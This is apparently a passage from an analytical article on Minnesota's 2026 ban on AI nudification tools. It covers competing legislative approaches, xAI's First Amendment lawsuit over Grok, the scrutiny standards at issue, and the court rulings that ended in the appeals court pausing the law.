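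But the rule also covers images that wrong nobody. In Minnesota, a woman cannot lawfully get an AI service to make a nude from her own clothed photo unless the tool requires technical skill. If consent separates a wrongful image from a harmless one, as Benn argues, the law prohibits some harmless images because companies cannot tell them from wrongful ones. The strength of this practical reason depends on how many people want such images of themselves and whether a company could reliably verify who they are.

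### Making the user the offender

Two Republican bills of May 2026 would instead have punished the people who use the technology. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026) would have made it a felony, punishable by up to two years in prison, to intentionally nudify an image of another person while knowing or having reason to know that the person did not consent.

SF 5310 would have punished creating or disseminating such images with up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Its title also mentions possession, but the text published by the Minnesota Legislature does not make possession an offence. The bill exempts purposes such as research, medical treatment and commercial work that the depicted person knew about. It would also have shielded online services from criminal liability for "content provided by another person," but it lists running a website to create such images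 as an aggravating factor.

Either bill would have covered a man who did what Ben did, but the nudification law would only let his victims sue the site. This is the best point in favour of Drew Roach's lone House vote against Maye Quade's bill. Session Daily reported that Roach wanted the state to pursue the perpetrators, and that he also objected that the bill would not stop someone who knew how to nudify a photo himself.

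xAI also puts the blame on users. It says that it strictly prohibits them from making nude or sexualised images of people without consent, and that it has sued some who evaded its blocks. The Minnesota Attorney General quotes a stock-market filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent company, which warns that "we may not have insight into, or control over," what third parties do with its AI. If that is true, it is hard on xAI to make it answer for every image. But it also weakens the idea that going after users is enough, because the company with the best view of them admits that it may not know what they are doing.

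The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota preferred putting the duty on companies for a very different reason from Maye Quade's. Writing for the group, Mohamed (2026) told the House Commerce Committee that the bill deters nudification "while not criminalizing individuals for what could be considered free speech." Someone who worries that a teenager could go to prison over a picture on his phone can therefore support the law without agreeing that the company is the main wrongdoer.

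### Who escapes under each approach

The case for putting the duty on companies is clearest when users are anonymous. Making the picture a felony is of little use if nobody knows who made it, which RAINN says is true for more than half of victims. But a victim who wants to sue a company has to know which tool made the picture, and fakes on porn sites usually aren't labeled with the tool's name. The Minnesota women knew because Jenny's photographs showed the DeepSwap page. The attorney general can avoid this problem by testing a site without waiting for a victim to trace an image to it.

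The law is harder to enforce against foreign sites. It gives Minnesota courts jurisdiction if either side lives in the state, so a Minnesotan can sue a company based anywhere. But the money is hard to collect from an operator with no American assets, who may ignore the judgment. A criminal law aimed at users has an advantage here, since the user may well live in Minnesota even if the company is based elsewhere. The advertising ban gives the state some indirect leverage, because foreign sites rely on American platforms to find customers. App stores probably fall outside the main prohibition, though, because Apple and Google do not own the nudify apps they distribute and nobody uses the store itself to make the image.

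A developer can stop offering a downloadable model, but it cannot switch off the copies that people already run on their own computers. The law mentions downloads, so a developer that keeps distributing a program for making nudes may face a penalty for each download. If installing and running the model takes real expertise, the developer could invoke the skill exemption, at least until somebody builds a simple app around it. Only a law against making the image would apply to a man who runs such a model at home without a company's servers, and the police could enforce it only if they learned that the image exists.

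For now, neither approach is in force in Minnesota. SF 5271 and SF 5310 were only proposals, and the appeals court's order of 2 October has put the nudification law on hold (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

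## The free-speech challenge from xAI

The appeals court issued that order in a lawsuit that xAI filed in federal court in Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. xAI is suing Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, whose office enforces the law. The company makes Grok Imagine, the image and video generator in the Grok chatbot, and claims that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It is mainly bringing a facial challenge, which means it is challenging the law as a whole rather than one particular use of it.

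xAI does not claim a right to nudify women against their will. It accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from sharing such images, and says its own rules already forbid users to make them. Its complaint is about what else the law covers, and what a company owes when a user gets past its rules. Ellison said there were plenty of worthy debates to have about AI policy, but "This is not one of them" (Fortune (2026)).

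### What xAI says is wrong with the law

Under the law, a company's liability depends on what a picture shows. The law allows Grok to soften the lighting in someone's holiday photo, but not to add an intimate part that the photo didn't show. xAI argues that the law therefore bans images based on their content, and courts treat such laws with suspicion.

xAI also says that the banned category is far too wide. Besides swimwear, it may include a man's bare chest, since the definition of "intimate part" refers to the breast "of a human being". The US Justice Department, which filed a statement in the case on 18 August, gave the example of an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. Federal law would not cover it, but Minnesota's might, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. xAI's own examples include a satirical picture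 of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The law has no exception for satire, art, journalism or medicine.

The law also applies whether or not the person shown agreed. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," the company's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court on 19 August.

The last objection is that the law treats a company that fights nudification like one that sells it. xAI says that in 2026 it has suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and it counts 244 arrests. None of this would be a defence if one more user managed to nudify an image. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar about to join the University of Minnesota, called this "basically strict liability" in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He thought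 xAI had strong arguments, the most important probably being that the law has no consent exception.

xAI puts its possible exposure at $50 billion for 100,000 images. That is 100,000 times $500,000, so it assumes that a court would count every image as a separate violation and impose the maximum each time. The law sets no minimum, and a court that chose $100 an image would reach only $10 million. But xAI can't know in advance what a court would choose, and far fewer images could be ruinous. A thousand at the maximum would cost $500 million. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside only slightly more than that for possible losses in all the lawsuits over Grok and some other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. The $50 billion is therefore a poor forecast, but it helps explain why a company might withdraw a lawful feature rather than trust its filters.

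### Whether a nudify tool is speech

The state first argues that the law regulates what a tool can do. Ellison's office compares Grok's nudifying function to computer code for 3D-printing guns and to software for breaking copy protection. Federal appeals courts have treated both as functional rather than expressive. In the copy-protection case, the court said that selling such software was no more expressive than selling lock picks to people who break into bookstores.

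The lock pick comparison fits a one-click undressing site reasonably well but is less convincing for a general image generator. Whether a lock pick is legal doesn't depend on which books are in the store, but Grok's output breaks the law only if the picture shows certain parts of a real person's body. Ellison's office itself writes that the law "targets images and videos that weaponize nudity", which sounds like it describes content.

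The state's second answer is that any speech belongs to the users. xAI's complaint describes Grok's output as images "that users create", so the state argues that xAI isn't speaking and has no free-speech right of its own to lose. The state also says xAI can't assert its users' free-speech rights for them, because it bans and even sues the ones who nudify people. That is fair for users like Ben, but xAI doesn't object to users who want a picture of a shirtless senator, and its interests seem to be the same as theirs.

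Kosseff considers it unsettled whose rights are at stake. They could be those of the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the picture. The recipient may have a claim because the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. Kosseff guesses that courts will protect some combination of the three, and that clear guidance will take years.

Attributing all the speech to users could also weaken the state's position on Section 230, which probably doesn't protect a company that generates the nude itself. If the state insists that users create the images, a company can more easily call them somebody else's content. The state can try to avoid this by arguing that a company can help make a picture without expressing anything through it, but the two positions are in tension.

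### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

If the law does restrict speech, the court must decide how strictly to review it. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must then show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive means of serving that interest, so the law fails if a narrower one would work as well.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict speech without regard to its content. Such a law must serve a substantial state interest that would be served less effectively without it, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law can pass this test even if a narrower alternative exists.

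The choice between intermediate and strict scrutiny matters a great deal for a rule aimed at toolmakers, because disabling a function stops harmless users too. Intermediate scrutiny allows Minnesota to block some harmless uses, but strict scrutiny would require it to explain why it could not have exempted consenting adults or protected companies that take reasonable precautions. At the hearing, Dunn proposed a "safe harbor" for such companies, along with a focus on consent and distribution.

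Ellison's office says intermediate scrutiny applies because the law targets the harm nudification does, not any message. It relies partly on cases about nude dancing, in which the Supreme Court let cities regulate clubs because of crime and other side effects. But in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court held that a law that singles out content on its face is subject to strict scrutiny even if the motive behind it is good. xAI seems to have the stronger argument here, because nobody can tell whether an image is "nudified" without looking at what it depicts, but this matters only if the court sees the case as one about images at all.

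The state says the law would also pass strict scrutiny, relying on Maye Quade's reasoning. xAI points to existing, narrower laws, including Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Ellison's office replies that these laws work only after an image has been made and discovered, and a user within a court's reach has been identified. It compares relying on them to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. This argument succeeds only if creating the image is itself a harm the state may prevent. xAI conceded that the state has an interest in stopping dissemination, but it maintains, much as Rozenshtein does, that creation raises a different interest.

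The state cites *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) to support going after the maker of a tool. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed copyright owners to pursue companies whose file-sharing software people used for piracy. The Court said that suing the distributor may be the only practical option when there are too many infringers, but it based liability on evidence that the companies had promoted their software for piracy. A site that advertises "Undress Any Girl You Want" is in much the same position, unlike a company that tries to prevent nudification.

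### Satire, consent and the images nobody defends

To win its facial challenge, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Finding a few lawful pictures that the law would block is not enough. The state therefore stresses plainly valid uses. The First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children or legally obscene material, and the study that counted 3 million sexualised Grok images estimated that 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

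Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, points out that such images of children are already illegal and that nothing in the Minnesota law is limited to minors (*The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, 2026). He is right, but these images still count in the state's favour, because applying the law to them can be constitutional even if another law covers the same conduct. Neither side has shown what proportion of the affected images is harmless. The state told the court that about 95% of deepfakes are nonconsensual and sexually explicit, but that figure doesn't measure how many people use Grok to see themselves in a swimsuit.

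The state answers some of xAI's examples better than others. On swimwear, Ellison's office says the law does not cover a swimmer who chose to appear in a Speedo, but does cover a fully clothed man whom an AI tool puts in one, because he did not choose to show his body in that picture. That account of the harm is coherent, but it confirms that the law can apply to images without nudity. The office adds that the federal court could ask the Minnesota Supreme Court to settle what "intimate part" means, which might narrow the law.

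The office argues that the law's realism test fully exempts parody. The test less clearly protects a photorealistic picture of a politician boxing shirtless, because a viewer who knows the fight never happened may well think the chest looks real. The office also suggests making the strongman picture in Photoshop, but a satirist would not need that advice if all satire were exempt.

On consent, the state says that a woman who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. That's true, but it shows only that the ban burdens her little. It doesn't explain what Minnesota gains by stopping her from using an app. The difficulty of checking consent is a better reason to ban even consensual use, and under strict scrutiny the state would probably have to show that a company can't check consent reliably.

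### Critics who dislike the apps

Several of the law's critics have no sympathy for xAI. Masnick writes that people should shun both nudify apps and Grok. But he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad and pretty clearly unconstitutional", and complains that it lets Elon Musk, who owns xAI, pose as a First Amendment martyr. Elizabeth Nolan Brown wrote in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that xAI "should win". She would aim the law at people who digitally undress others without consent and then share the images to harass or embarrass them.

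Brown's version would leave out the Minnesota women, since nobody has shown that Ben shared anything, so she disagrees with Maye Quade about more than the law's wording. Masnick's criticism conflicts less with Maye Quade's aim, because he mostly objects to missing limits that a legislature could add. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota also thought some of the language went too far, although it had welcomed a law that spared individual users from prosecution.

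### What saved an earlier Minnesota law

Masnick's main evidence is *State v. Casillas*, a 2020 decision of the Minnesota Supreme Court. It concerned the state's law against sharing real private sexual images without consent. The state asked the court to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech, and the court refused. It applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law anyway, because the legislature had limited it in several ways. The nudification law lacks most of those limits:

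| | Law upheld in *Casillas* | Nudification law |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Sharing an image | Letting a user make an image, or making it for the user |
| State of mind | Intentional sharing, by someone who knew or should have known that the person expected privacy | None required |
| Consent | No offence if the person consented to the sharing | No defence |
| Exemptions | Seven, including medical, commercial, scientific and public-interest uses | Tools that require technical skill |
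| Public matters | Covers private speech only | Can cover images of public officials |

The nudification law has its own limits, since it covers only realistic images of identifiable people. It is also a civil law, whereas Casillas faced a criminal charge, and courts are usually stricter about requiring proof of intent when a defendant could go to prison. A state court's reading of the First Amendment also does not bind the federal judges hearing xAI's case.

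Still, *Casillas* helps xAI more than Ellison's office admits. The office cites it for the claim that revenge porn is "constitutionally unprotected", but the court declined to say that and instead held that the state may punish people for sharing such images under a carefully limited law.

Minnesota could add some of the missing limits without giving up Maye Quade's approach. Exemptions for medicine and news would take little protection away from victims. A consent exception would work if companies had to verify who was in the photo. An intent requirement would be harder to add, because a company usually can't know about a particular image before its system makes it. If the law required that knowledge, it would apply only after a complaint, which is the delay she wanted to end. A safe harbour for companies with good safeguards would avoid this problem, though victims of images that got past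 the safeguards would have no claim against the company.

### The rulings so far

Courts have so far ruled only on whether Minnesota may enforce the law in the meantime, not on whether it is constitutional. To get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably win and that without the injunction it would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair. The court also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

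Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's emergency request on 31 July, the day before the law took effect. In his *Order* (2026), he noted that xAI had filed the motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law, a delay that "suggests that harm is not immediate." Ellison's office later pointed out that opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to start the same day as the nudify law, had sued before the ban was signed or within about a week afterward. Those opponents got a ruling in July.

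After the August hearing, Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He again relied on the delay and found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He did not yet decide the First Amendment question, but he described the law much as Maye Quade would, as a response to the state's conclusion that curtailing users "after harmful images are circulated is not enough."

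In *Judge* (2026), Masnick attacked the idea that a company can lose its claim to irreparable harm by waiting three months. Courts have often treated even a brief loss of free-speech rights as irreparable. But a recent appeals ruling supported Frank. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota, refused to block the state's law on election deepfakes because a legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

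xAI gave notice of its appeal on the day of Frank's ruling. He then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. The Eighth Circuit granted that request on 2 October in a one-sentence order without reasons, CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reported. The judges may have thought that three months is very different from 16, or that xAI will probably win on free speech. The order is bad news for the law's supporters either way, but it tells them nothing about which parts they would need to fix. No later ruling has been reported.

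### Grok in Minnesota while the law was in force

The law was in force for two months. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared penalties. By September, the law had changed what Grok offered in the state, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

Maye Quade responded to the suit by saying that companies need only turn nudification off. xAI's conduct partly supports her. One of its witnesses described an image-editing feature that the company could deactivate selectively, and Ellison's office used this to argue that obeying the law would be a small burden on xAI. But turning off an editing feature can also block harmless edits. If Minnesotans lost those too, the law had the chilling effect that xAI complains of, even though xAI chose how much to withdraw. Her answer also does not address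 satirists or consenting adults.

Other companies did not follow xAI. Around the time of the August hearing, FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* reported that some apps were still making explicit images, nearly three weeks after the ban began.
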